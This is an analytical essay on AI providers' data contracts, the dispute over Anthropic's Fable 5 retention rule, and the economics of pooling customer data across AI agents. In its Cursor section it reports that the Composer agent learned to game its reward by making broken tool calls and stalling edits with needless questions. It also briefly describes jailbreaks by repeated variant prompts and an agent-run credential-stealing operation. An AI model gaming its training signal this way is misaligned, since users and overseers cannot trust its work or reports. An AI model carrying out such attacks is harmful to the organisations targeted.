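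The contracts also limit how customers can use an agent's outputs. A truck maker owns the bids its agent drafts, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all limit the use of outputs to develop competing models. An earlier version of OpenAI's agreement, the *Business Terms*, let customers use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models, and to train models that sort or classify data if they kept those models in-house. Anthropic's archived commercial terms bar customers from using its services to build competing products, services or models, though Anthropic can approve exceptions for model training.

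These limits make it harder for firms to follow Nadella's advice to build their own AI capability. A truck maker with ten thousand corrected bids has excellent data for training a small private model, but the provider's models wrote much of it. It is unclear whether a model that only writes fire-truck bids "competes" with a general one, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise asking the provider before training one.

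### Gaps in the wording

Dinneen and Vagle find the promises vague about what they protect. OpenAI's agreement defines "input" as whatever customers "input", and Anthropic's defines outputs as "responses generated" by its services. If a provider's software condensed a thousand sessions into the note "truck makers usually correct delivery times upwards", the note might count as neither input nor output, because no customer typed it or received it as an answer. This is plausible, since Anthropic has published a method for removing identifying details from conversations and sorting them into categories of use, at least for safety monitoring.

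A promise not to train models on customer data can also leave other uses open. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to contracts, records Anthropic's promise as "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." A provider could still turn a customer's corrected bids into a test and use the scores to choose between two versions of its next model. None of the text would enter the weights, but every customer would get a model that was better at bids. Dinneen and Vagle ask whether a ban on training would cover using customer data to improve standing instructions, the routing of requests between models, or classifiers, which are separate models that flag harmful requests. OpenAI's promise not to use customer data to "develop or improve the Services" is broader, but they doubt that it covers work that customers never see.

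All of these would be ways to learn across customers without training the main model. A provider could therefore gain some of the advantage Patel predicts while keeping its promise as worded.

Dinneen and Vagle may overstate the gaps, because a contract can protect data in more than one clause. OpenAI's earlier terms treated customers' content as confidential information, which OpenAI could use only to carry out the agreement. Building a private test from a truck maker's bids would be hard to defend under that clause, however "improve" is interpreted. It is less clear whether the clause would cover a note about truck makers in general, since the note may no longer contain any one firm's information.

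They propose that the contract protect everything the provider receives or infers from a customer's use, list the permitted uses, such as counting tokens for billing, and forbid the rest. Some buyers have already obtained stricter wording. In its agreement for US government purchasers, OpenAI also promises not to train any models on their content, except for that customer's own benefit, and not to use the content "otherwise for commercial advantage". The second promise would forbid a provider from studying a customer's bids to plan a competing product, even if it trained no model on them.

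Even a well-drafted promise may not last, because providers usually keep the right to change their terms. Anthropic emails customers when it updates its commercial terms, but notice helps little if the customer cannot easily leave. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, override its main agreement where the two conflict. They also exclude any warranty that content will be secure in beta services, so a truck maker that tries an agent feature in beta may have less protection than it expects.

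### The dispute over Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, the most powerful model it had offered for general use, and began keeping the model's prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that sold it. The rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements for that model and allowed no opt-out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Customers could keep zero data retention by staying with older Claude models.

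Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through, and a system that keeps no record of earlier requests cannot detect the pattern. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about fifty organisations in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and other credentials between sessions.

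Within a day, Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 because of the data retention rule, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* (2026), which cited The Verge. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* noted that Microsoft kept selling the model to its customers. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the model.

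Small customers objected too. Writing as the owner of a mortgage company in Georgia, Davis (2026) points out in *“Trust Us” Is Not a Control Surface* that an agent's request contains far more than the user types. The software around the model may attach years of notes and files to a one-line question, and the provider then retains those as well. A truck maker that asked for help with one paragraph could leave its pricing history on Anthropic's servers for a month.

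Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June because of US export controls, which interrupted the dispute but were unrelated to it, and restored the model on 1 July after adding a new safeguard (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The retention rule still applied when the model returned.

Competition put more pressure on Anthropic. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previews a system that looks for misuse across requests while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI would receive only a signal about the type of activity. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* quotes Aaron Levie, chief executive of the file-storage company Box, predicting on an earnings call that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see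 it in the revenue".

Anthropic gave way at the start of September, less than three months after introducing the rule. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system designed with more than 100 customers, including a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks, among them Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention. Anthropic added that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will."

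The system entered public beta in November. The customer stores the prompts and answers in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated software scans them for patterns of misuse and sends the customer alerts that contain no prompts or answers. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the text, and that nobody uses it to train models or classifiers. The promise about classifiers closes one of the gaps that Dinneen and Vagle identified.

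Popular AI had already objected, in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (2026), that moving a compulsory copy of the data to the customer's cloud does not eliminate it. The customer also has to pay for the storage and investigate the alerts. A bank already has a department to investigate them, but a truck maker with two IT staff may not.

For Fable 5.2, the current version, Anthropic still keeps text for at least 30 days by default. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use the model with zero data retention for their own internal applications, but only for a limited time while they move to the new system. Anthropic may change or withdraw this option.

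The dispute partly tests Patel's prediction that firms will accept worse data terms to get a better model. Many large firms refused, and Anthropic backed down. But Anthropic had asked only to store their text, a much smaller demand than asking to train on it, and OpenAI was offering better terms. Other customers accepted the 30-day rule, and nobody has published a count of those who left or stayed away.

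Although the banks compete for the same clients and any of them could have rejected a shared provider, their security chiefs' group helped design the barriers that would let them all use one. That fits the forecast that rivals will share a provider with barriers between them better than the forecast that they will keep to separate systems.

### Why a breach would be hard to notice

Suppose a provider breaks its promise and trains on one truck maker's corrections. Two years later, a rival's agent starts adding a maintenance schedule to every railway bid, as the first maker taught its own agent to do. The first maker may suspect the provider, but the model could have learned this from public tenders, from the rival's own notes, or from a customer that had agreed to training. Dinneen and Vagle point out that without a whistleblower or compulsory disclosure, customers can only guess whether the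 provider kept its promise.

A customer could test whether its prompts were used for training by including an invented gearbox code and torque figure in them, then asking each new model about that gearbox. If a model gave the invented figure, that would be strong evidence of a breach, but failure to give it would prove very little, because training can teach a model a general habit without making it memorise an odd detail.

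Outsiders have caught one AI company taking data it did not need. The investor Tunguz reports that in July 2026 a security researcher took apart Grok Build, a coding tool from the AI company xAI, and found that it had uploaded a developer's code to xAI's cloud during a session that did not use AI. xAI then disabled the behaviour. The researcher could discover the upload because the tool ran on the user's computer. Training is harder to check because it happens in the provider's data centre, where customers cannot inspect it.

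### What audits, sealed processors and keys can prove

Anthropic, like cloud companies, makes SOC 2 reports available to customers. These audits cover security procedures, so they give little evidence about what text a model was trained on unless the auditor also examined the training records.

Confidential computing gives stronger evidence about one machine. It relies on processors that keep a running program's memory encrypted and issue a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. The truck maker's software can check the attestation before sending anything, so the truck maker knows which program will handle its bid and that the provider's staff cannot simply read the machine's memory.

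An attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program keeps data confidential. A program that copies every prompt to a log can still have a valid attestation. The check is most useful when an independent expert has read the code, and even then it covers only data sent to the attested machine.

Encryption keys held by the customer protect stored copies, and the truck maker's access log shows when the safety software opened them. But the provider's machines need readable text to draft a bid, and the customer can't use the key to confirm that nobody made a second copy at that point. Anthropic says that neither it nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer, but this is again a promise that the customer can't check with the key.

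Customers can avoid relying on Anthropic for this by using Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, where the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. Anthropic then has much less opportunity to learn from the bids. The truck maker has to trust Amazon or Google instead, which gives the largest clouds another advantage as hosts for AI agents.

All these methods show that certain kinds of access to the data were blocked. To prove that a provider did not train on a customer's data, an auditor would need a complete record of the text used in every training run and a way to confirm that the record was complete.

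### What the law can repair

A truck maker that found proof of a leak would probably first seek compensation under its contract. OpenAI's earlier terms capped its liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Under such a cap, a maker that spent €200,000 a year on its agent and lost €5 million in orders because of a leak could recover at most €200,000.

The same terms lifted the liability cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, so it might not have applied to secret training on forbidden data, though it would have applied to an ordinary mistake. They also sent most disputes to a single arbitrator and ruled out class actions, so each of twenty truck makers would have had to bring its own case. Because arbitration is usually private, the other nineteen might not have found out if one had won.

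A low chance of detection weakens the deterrent further. If a customer has a 2 percent chance of proving misuse, the penalty must be more than fifty times the provider's gain to make misuse unprofitable.

Trade-secret law can offer a customer more than a refund. A court can order a company to stop using a secret, delete it or perhaps pay royalties, but only if the owner took reasonable steps to keep the information secret and the information is valuable because others do not know it. Sharing the information with a provider that has no express duty of confidentiality may destroy this protection.

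The owner also has to identify a specific secret. A formula for pricing ten years of spare parts would probably qualify, but "everything our agent learned about selling to railways" would not, even though it may be worth more. Dinneen and Vagle think most of the value in a firm's AI use comes from diffuse knowledge like this, made up of ordinary facts that become useful in combination. The law can protect a combination of public facts, but only if its value comes from being secret.

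American competition law helps even less. The Sherman Act, the main federal statute, punishes companies for excluding competitors, but not for exploiting customers. A dominant provider could require customers to let it train on their data as a condition of access, and a truck maker would have no claim unless the condition also shut out other providers. If the provider later entered the truck maker's own market, a court would normally welcome the added competition. The truck maker would have a case only if the provider threatened to monopolise that market.

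European law does treat exploitation by a dominant company as an offence in itself. The European Commission investigated Amazon over claims that it used private data from independent sellers on its marketplace to compete with them. Amazon promised to stop, and the EU later wrote a similar duty into its Digital Markets Act. Dinneen and Vagle still expect little help for AI customers, because the Act's list of regulated services omits AI, ordinary cases take years, and companies often carry out voluntary commitments only in part.

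Dinneen and Vagle suggest four reforms. Governments could let firms compare their negotiated data terms without fear of liability under competition law, require outside audits of training data, forbid providers to exploit what they learn from customers without consent, and set fixed damages for breaches. A rule like the third already applies to American telephone companies, which may not use what they learn from carrying customers' calls for their own marketing without consent. Dinneen and Vagle do not press for all four reforms at once, because early rules could hold back useful competition.

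The freedom to compare terms might matter most to smaller firms. The largest banks could work on Anthropic's safeguards together, while a truck maker usually negotiates alone and does not know what terms its rivals got. If all twenty makers knew the best terms, each could ask for them and would have less reason to look for a separate provider.

### Deleting a file and removing a lesson

A customer that leaves a cloud company can download its files, check that the copy is complete and have the originals deleted. If it controls the encryption key, it can destroy the key and make any forgotten backup unreadable. AI contracts offer something similar for stored text. OpenAI's earlier terms, for example, promised to delete customers' content within 30 days of the contract ending, unless the law required OpenAI to keep it.

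That clause would not cover what a model has already learned from a customer's data. Suppose a provider trains a model on a truck maker's bids in 2027 and the maker leaves in 2028. The provider can delete every bid on time while the model still uses what it learned from them. Researchers are working on machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular information from a trained model, but this is still far harder than deleting a database record. The provider could leave the bids out of its next model's training data, but some of what the old model learned from them might carry over if the new one is trained on the old one's answers.

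Storing everything an agent learns about the truck maker in separate notes and adapters (sets of extra weights) avoids most of this problem, because the provider can delete both without changing the shared model. The maker therefore needs to ask before the work starts where the provider will store what the agent learns, because a deletion clause cannot separate those lessons from the shared model once they have been trained into it.

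## How much learning across customers is worth

A provider gains much from training a shared model on its customers' lessons only if pooling them makes its product much better. Patel's feedback loop also depends on how long the improvement continues.

### Two providers and a learning curve

Hagiu and Wright model an incumbent and a newcomer that compete repeatedly for the same customers, here once a year. Each product has a standalone value, s, which is what it would be worth to a customer if the firm had learned nothing from use. Learning adds a further value, f(N), where N is the number of years the firm has already served the market. This value rises with N up to a limit. Both firms set a price each year, and customers buy the product whose total value exceeds its price by more. All customers are alike, so they all buy from the same firm.

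A firm may sell below cost to win customers whose data will improve its product. How far it will go depends on δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of one euro received next year. Hagiu and Wright start from the point where both firms have learned everything they can and work backwards. Rearranged, their result is that the newcomer (E) beats the incumbent (I), this year and in every later year, if

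s_E + L_E ≥ s_I + L_I

where, for each firm,

L = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δ × f(N + 1) + δ² × f(N + 2) + …]

L is a weighted average of what the firm's learning would be worth to a customer if the firm won every year from now on. Earlier years count for more.

Suppose δ is 0.9, and each year of learning makes a bid agent worth €10,000 a year more to a truck maker, up to a limit of €30,000. The incumbent has already had its three years, so its L is €30,000. The newcomer starts from nothing:

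L_E = 0.1 × (€0 + 0.9 × €10,000 + 0.81 × €20,000) + 0.729 × €30,000 = €24,390

The newcomer therefore wins if its standalone value is at least €5,610 higher, even though the incumbent's learning is worth €30,000 more today.

If the newcomer's underlying model is worth €6,000 more per customer each year, it has to charge each customer €24,000 less than cost in the first year, €14,000 less in the second and €4,000 less in the third. After that it earns €6,000 a year per customer. The net gain has a present value of about €3,900 per customer, if investors will cover the early losses.

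A newcomer that learns faster needs an even smaller standalone advantage. If better algorithms let it gain €12,000 a year, up to €36,000, an advantage of about €730 would be enough.

### When each customer's data stays separate

In the version above, the firm learns across customers. When it wins a year, the product improves for everyone, which makes the next year easier to win, so its lead lasts.

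Hagiu and Wright then turn to within-customer learning, where N instead counts only the years the firm has served one customer. That customer's switching cost grows every year, but there is no network effect, so a truck maker's agent gets no better when other truck makers buy the same one.

If the newcomer needs a €5,610 advantage to win when firms pool data, it needs the same advantage when they don't. Pooling changes only how much the winner earns.

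Suppose the two products have equal standalone value, so the incumbent wins in both versions. With pooling, the newcomer would learn almost nothing from a single truck maker that switched to it, because one customer is a tiny part of the market. The newcomer's product would stay €30,000 worse, so the incumbent can charge €30,000 above cost every year. Those profits have a present value of €300,000 per customer.

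Without pooling, the truck maker could switch to the newcomer and train its agent by itself in three years. The incumbent has to offer a price that makes staying at least as attractive, which cuts its profit to €56,100. A ban on pooling could therefore save customers a lot of money while leaving them all with the same provider.

### How far the result reaches

The model assumes identical customers and one winner a year, so no market in it ever has two successful providers at once. It therefore can't rule out that such a ban would divide a real market.

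If customers have different histories, learning from each one separately can keep a market divided, as in the earlier example of four providers that each hold a quarter of it. If providers pool data across customers, a small lead in total data could draw every customer to the provider with the lead.

Hagiu and Wright also use the same learning curve to compare the two kinds of learning. In practice, a year of bids from twenty makers contains much more to learn from than a year of bids from one. A ban on pooling would therefore change the curve, probably lowering it and making it rise more slowly.

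Customers' secrecy could help or hurt a newcomer. If it begins after one provider has done its learning, it can protect that provider. *Data-enabled learning* (Hagiu and Wright, 2021) points out that privacy rules do the most harm to the firm that is behind, since it still has to learn what the leader already knows. In the example above, if secrecy made the newcomer take ten years instead of three to gain the same €30,000, the advantage it needs would rise from €5,610 to about €12,400.

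An AI agent will often learn both from each customer and across customers, which creates a network effect. A truck maker that expects to build up years of notes with one provider also wants that provider to have the best pooled lessons, so it has to guess which provider the other truck makers will choose. If they all expect the incumbent to win, they may all choose it even if the newcomer is better.

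Hagiu and Wright work this out for two free products that start with no data. Suppose pooled lessons are eventually worth €20,000 a year to a customer, and a customer's own notes are worth €10,000 after one year. The newcomer must then be 0.9 × €10,000 = €9,000 better to be sure of winning. If either kind of learning disappears, any advantage is enough, so a ban on pooling would help the newcomer in this example.

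These formulas come from the June 2020 draft. In the abstract of the final 2023 article, Hagiu and Wright describe the same two kinds of learning and the same coordination problem among customers, and add privacy policy and "killer data acquisitions". They do not mention in the abstract that the winning condition is the same for both kinds of learning, so the source for that result is the draft.

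### What search engines gain from more searches

The model takes the learning curve as given. Search engines offer some of the best measurements of a real one, because they learn from every click which result a user wanted. But a large search engine may also have better algorithms than a small one, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of having more data.

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues avoided this problem in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025) by working with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for the same queries using different amounts of its past click data, from 0.1 percent to all of it. Assessors who didn't know where the results came from then rated a sample on a seven-point scale.

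For popular queries, the quality of results stopped rising at about 20 percent of Cliqz's data, and Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was still rising with all of Cliqz's data. Each rare query came up only about once a week, but together they made up 74 percent of all searches. Klein and colleagues think the true effect of data is probably larger, because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts of data.

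Requests for bids probably follow a similar pattern. Nearly every buyer of a fire truck asks about delivery dates and warranties, so one maker's old bids contain plenty of examples. Very few ask for a ladder that works at −40 °C, and an agent that has seen a hundred makers' bids is much more likely to have seen that request than an agent that has seen only one maker's.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) found a flatter curve at Bing, which is far larger than Cliqz. Each doubling of the number of past searches raised the click-through rate, a standard measure of relevance, by about the same amount, so going from one thousand searches to two thousand helped about as much as going from one million to two million. By this estimate, giving Bing all of Google's search data would raise its click-through rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

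Such a small improvement would hardly affect competition. In simulations by Allcott and colleagues, forced data sharing left Google's share of US desktop searches unchanged at 88.9 percent, while removing users' inertia and their mistaken beliefs about Bing cut it to 75.8 percent. They call the data-sharing analysis speculative because it relies on strong assumptions and extrapolates from new queries to popular ones.

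The two studies disagree about data sharing, but their measurements are compatible because Cliqz was at the steep beginning of the curve and Bing was much further along. The studies also measured different things, since people may rate one page of results higher than another without bothering to change search engine. A company choosing a bid agent would test it more carefully than most people test a search engine, so a small difference in quality could matter more.

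### Forecasts from many products and many firms

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, used Amazon's sales forecasts to separate two ways of having more data. Amazon can have a longer sales history for one product, or it can have more products in the same category. In theory both should help. The error should shrink in proportion to

1/√N + 1/√T

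where N is the number of products and T is the number of periods in each history. Four times as many products should halve the first part of the error.

Bajari and colleagues' 2018 working paper found that a longer history improved Amazon's forecasts, but by less and less as the history grew. Adding products made almost no difference. The forecasts also improved over time for reasons unrelated to either kind of data, which suggests that Amazon's models got better.

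The history of one product resembles what an agent learns from one truck maker, and the number of products resembles the number of truck makers in a pool. The comparison is imperfect because products are not customers and all of Amazon's data belonged to one company. Still, if bids behave like Amazon's sales, most of the gain would come from what an agent learns from each customer separately.

Colla Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, helps to explain when pooling matters. In his simplest model, a firm tries to predict an outcome, such as whether a bid will win, from one piece of information, such as the price. S is the share of the variation in outcomes that this information could explain if the firm understood the relationship perfectly. With n past cases, the firm achieves this fraction of the best possible improvement:

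n / (n + 1/S − 1)

Suppose one truck maker has 100 old bids and a pool of twenty makers has 2,000.

| What the information could explain (S) | One maker, 100 bids | Pool, 2,000 bids |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of the variation | 92% of the possible improvement | Over 99% |
| 1 percent of the variation | 50% | 95% |

A maker can learn nearly everything from its own bids when the information is useful. If the information is only slightly useful, the pool nearly doubles what a maker can learn, but there is less to learn.

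Colla Rizzi also finds that data and better technology reinforce each other when a firm has little of either, and substitute for each other when it has a lot. For a provider with a poor model and few bids, improving one makes improving the other more valuable. A provider with an excellent model needs fewer bids to reach the same accuracy, so it would lose less if truck makers refused to share data.

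The formula assumes that the relationship is the same for everyone in the data. If one maker wins by charging less and another wins despite charging more, pooling their bids would mislead both.

### A coding tool that learns from its users

Search and sales forecasting are simpler than an AI agent's work. The best evidence on agents comes from Cursor, a coding-tool company that trains on the reactions of many customers at once.

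Cursor's Tab feature suggests the next edit while a programmer types. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that a version trained this way made 21 percent fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28 percent higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, so the training mostly cut suggestions they would have rejected.

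Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on live sessions and can produce a new version every five hours. In a test that gave some users a version trained this way, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and delays fell by 10.3 percent, according to Daily Dose of Data Science.

The training also taught Composer to make broken tool calls to avoid a low score, and to put off edits by asking needless questions, according to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post. A bid agent trained on pooled win-and-loss records could go wrong in a similar way, for instance by learning to underprice every bid.

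Cursor's gains from training on live use are real but modest, and new versions may add to them. Cursor tested whether this training helps, but didn't compare data from ten firms with data from a thousand, so its results don't show when data from additional customers stops adding much. Programmers also react within seconds, whereas a truck maker waits months to hear whether it won an order. Cursor also plans versions that specialise in one organisation's work, which would be learning within a customer.

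Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning* that the benefits of pooling data often run out after relatively few customers. Sometimes a few large customers, such as farms, hospitals or law firms, can supply all the data a product needs. That makes confidentiality a weaker barrier to concentration, because a provider may need only a few customers willing to share their data.

### Why banks and insurers pool their records

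Some fierce competitors share data without any discount. Thousands of banks contribute to Falcon, a card-fraud detection system that dates from 1992 and now belongs to the American company FICO. They send card transactions, with details such as the amount, time, place and type of shop, and mark the ones that turned out to be fraudulent. FICO trains its models on the combined records, and the system then scores how suspicious each new transaction looks.

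A bank receives scores for its own customers' transactions and never sees another bank's records. It doesn't have to share with the pool how it decides whom to lend to, which customers are most profitable or what offers it plans to make. It also chooses the score at which it blocks a card.

A thief who tests stolen cards with a one-euro purchase may try cards from ten banks in an afternoon, and each bank alone might see too few cases to notice. The banks lose very little by sharing their records, because a rival that gets better at spotting this trick doesn't win customers from the bank that reported it. L is therefore small in the supplier-choice condition Q > p × L + E.

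FICO has long claimed that Falcon protects about two-thirds of the world's payment cards. One operator therefore became very large, but Visa and Mastercard also score transactions with data from their own networks, and a bank can use several scores together.

American insurers pool their claims data for a different reason, which is that forecasts based on few claims are unreliable. If claims arrive independently, an insurer that estimates their frequency from n claims has a typical relative error of about 1/√n. That is 10 percent for an insurer with 100 claims and 1 percent for a pool with 10,000. With a million claims the error would be 0.1 percent, so the last 990,000 claims improve the estimate much less than the first 10,000.

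Insurers formed the Insurance Services Office (ISO) in 1971 by combining several older rating bureaus. Insurers report their premiums and losses for each type of policy to ISO, which uses the data to estimate what claims will cost. It once published suggested rates that included expenses and profit. Around 1990 it switched to publishing only the expected cost of claims, and each insurer now adds its own expenses and profit margin. Insurers also keep their own methods for choosing customers.

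In property and liability insurance, learning across customers became concentrated in one company while the insurers' own market stayed divided. ISO, now part of the listed company Verisk, became the dominant pool of claims data for most kinds of these policies, yet well over a thousand insurers still sell them. The pool probably helps small insurers survive, because without it only the largest would have enough claims to set sensible prices.

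Truck makers could set up something similar for the technical part of their bids, such as a record of which specifications contradict each other. A provider would have a good chance of getting that data if it promised to return only the combined result, as ISO and FICO do.

### RealPage and the limits of a willing pool

Competitors may also want to pool data that they can't legally pool. RealPage sells software that recommends apartment rents. Landlords gave it private information about their signed leases, including rents and dates, and the software used that information to suggest rents to them and to competing landlords.

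In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage under the Sherman Act. They alleged that landlords were sharing sensitive data through RealPage's software and aligning their rents instead of competing. They also alleged that RealPage had about 80 percent of the market for such software and that its store of private data kept competitors out. RealPage denied breaking the law.

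Under a settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may still train its models on such data if it is at least twelve months old and doesn't come from active leases. The models may not estimate price effects for any area smaller than a state. The case didn't produce a verdict, and RealPage admitted no wrongdoing.

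The landlords had little reason to object to the pool, because it was their tenants who stood to lose. Fraud scoring differs mainly in that it works against thieves. Insurers' pools are legally safer, partly because a 1945 federal law exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust law where states regulate it.

Using the same pricing software as a competitor isn't necessarily illegal. In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same program, which didn't pool their confidential data. An AI provider could therefore sell one bid agent to all twenty truck makers. But if that agent used one maker's current quotations to recommend a price to another, the makers and the provider might face a case like the one against RealPage, even if every maker had agreed to that use.

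Secrecy and competition law therefore prevent the sharing of some of the same information. A truck maker refuses to share its current prices because a rival could use them to undercut it. If all twenty makers were willing to share their prices, a regulator might stop them because they would no longer need to undercut each other.

### Which lessons carry from one firm to another

A lesson is worth pooling only if it is right for other firms, and a firm will share it willingly only if rivals wouldn't gain much from knowing it. Four lessons that a bid agent might learn at one truck maker show different combinations of these conditions.

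| Lesson | Is it right for other truck makers? | What happens if rivals learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search the order system by part number, because staff misspell product names | Usually | Almost nothing |
| Railway buyers reject offers without a maintenance schedule | Yes, if they sell to railways | The maker loses an advantage in railway bids |
| Add six weeks to deliveries in autumn | No | Rivals can promise faster delivery |
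| This buyer expects 4 percent off our list price | No, because their list prices differ | Rivals can undercut the maker |

Lessons about using tools carry over best from one customer to another. An agent that has learned to check whether a search returned every page of results, or to retry when a database fails to respond, can do the same for a hospital or a bank. Cursor's Tab learned a similar lesson when it got better at judging whether to interrupt. A provider can collect such lessons from any industry, so it has little need to get them from the truck makers.

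One firm's prices and delays don't carry over to other firms at all. If autumn adds six weeks to one maker's delays and takes two weeks off another's, the average is two extra weeks, which is wrong by four weeks for both. A provider that trained its shared model on these facts would risk a lawsuit and get a worse model. The facts belong in each maker's own notes, where they are most useful.

Firms and providers are most likely to fight over lessons about an industry, because these lessons apply to most competitors and are valuable to their owner only while competitors don't know them. A provider could probably learn what railway buyers usually want from a handful of makers, as the flattening curves for popular searches suggest. But it could learn how an Arctic airport chooses a fire truck only from one of the few makers that have sold to one, and those makers have the most reason to refuse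 to share what they know.

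## How AI providers improve when customer data is closed to them

Bid agents could still get better every few months even if every fire-truck maker refused to let AI providers learn from its bids, as long as providers could learn enough from other sources. Patel's forecast and the argument that secrecy will keep the market divided both depend on confidential customer data making a model much better. If other sources work nearly as well, secrecy will neither stop the leading provider from improving nor protect the smaller ones.

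### Experts who write the tasks

Some providers pay people who already know the work. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes companies such as Mercor and Surge AI, which recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors to help AI developers, sometimes for hundreds of dollars an hour. Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Law in Action.

A retired sales engineer might invent a request for forty airport fire trucks, with a price list and a contradiction hidden on page 212. The engineer also writes a marking scheme that awards points for finding the contradiction and deducts them for promising delivery before the chassis can arrive. The model attempts the task many times, another model marks each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The provider gets a better model and a reusable test.

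A small amount of human teaching can have a large effect. In 2022 OpenAI had about forty contractors write example answers and rank its models' answers. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this work to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

The evidence on specialist work is less direct. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that more than 100 former investment bankers were building financial models for OpenAI. On OpenAI's own test of a junior banker's spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 68.4 percent in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 scored 87.3 percent the following March. OpenAI did not say how much of the gain came from the bankers' work, and it improved other parts of the training too.

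Experts learned much of what they sell at earlier employers. Law in Action cites a Wall Street Journal report that Mercor tried to buy old work materials from people on LinkedIn, who said they did not own the rights. After a data breach, contractors sued Mercor, alleging that the stolen data included screenshots of their work and so exposed their other employers' information as well as their own. A truck maker whose AI provider isolates its data perfectly could therefore still lose a pricing method when one of its engineers retires and starts writing marking schemes.

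The truck maker might find it hard to hold the provider responsible. xAI sued OpenAI over secrets that former xAI employees allegedly took with them. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the case for good because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. That case was about employees, but a truck maker suing over a contractor's marking scheme would probably also have to show what the provider knew. A provider that bought a former employee's old bid files would be in a much weaker position than one that hired someone who remembered what was in them.

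### Simulated workplaces

A provider can also build a simulated office. The provider copies the kind of software a manufacturer uses, such as an order system, a mailbox and a file store, and fills it with invented records. The agent prepares a bid there, and a program checks whether the total is right, whether the quotation is in the system and whether the agent emailed anyone it shouldn't have. The agent can attempt the same bid a thousand times, which no customer would tolerate.

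According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, training in simulation has worked very well for coding because a programmer's computer is fairly easy to reproduce. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor made Composer 2.5 by taking Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model, training it further on a large collection of code, and then training it in a simulated version of Cursor's own product. Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. Cursor has not disclosed all its training data and has also trained Composer on live use, so the result can't be attributed to simulation alone.

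Simulated training environments have to closely resemble real ones. Federico Cassano explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is simulated. It may then learn habits that suit the simulation but fail in real work. People are harder to simulate than software, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A simulated buyer who accepts every sensible offer won't prepare an agent for a real buyer who reopens the price after agreeing to a deal.

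These offices are expensive to build, but a provider can use the resulting skill for all its customers. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such offices within a year. If customers close their data, a provider with that much money can buy part of what it would have learned from the data, which a small competitor often can't afford to do.

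### The provider as its own customer

Anthropic can study how Claude performs for its own staff without any customer's permission. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) takes its headline figure from the company's securities filing. According to the filing, the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was also more than 45 times the 2024 level. In September, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

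Staff give the agents real tasks, correct them and notice where they fail. The company gets bug reports, new tests, possible training examples and faster research. Anthropic's figures show how much work Claude does at the company, but not how much that work improves the next model. An engineer who contributes 45 times as much code has not necessarily made 45 times as much progress.

Still, this is a feedback loop like the one Patel describes, and it runs inside one company. A better model speeds up the research that produces the next one, and customers' secrecy doesn't slow the loop. It is strongest in software and AI research. A provider like Anthropic can get some experience of ordinary office work from its own sales and finance departments, but not of tasks specific to other industries, such as pricing fire trucks.

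### Users who agree to training

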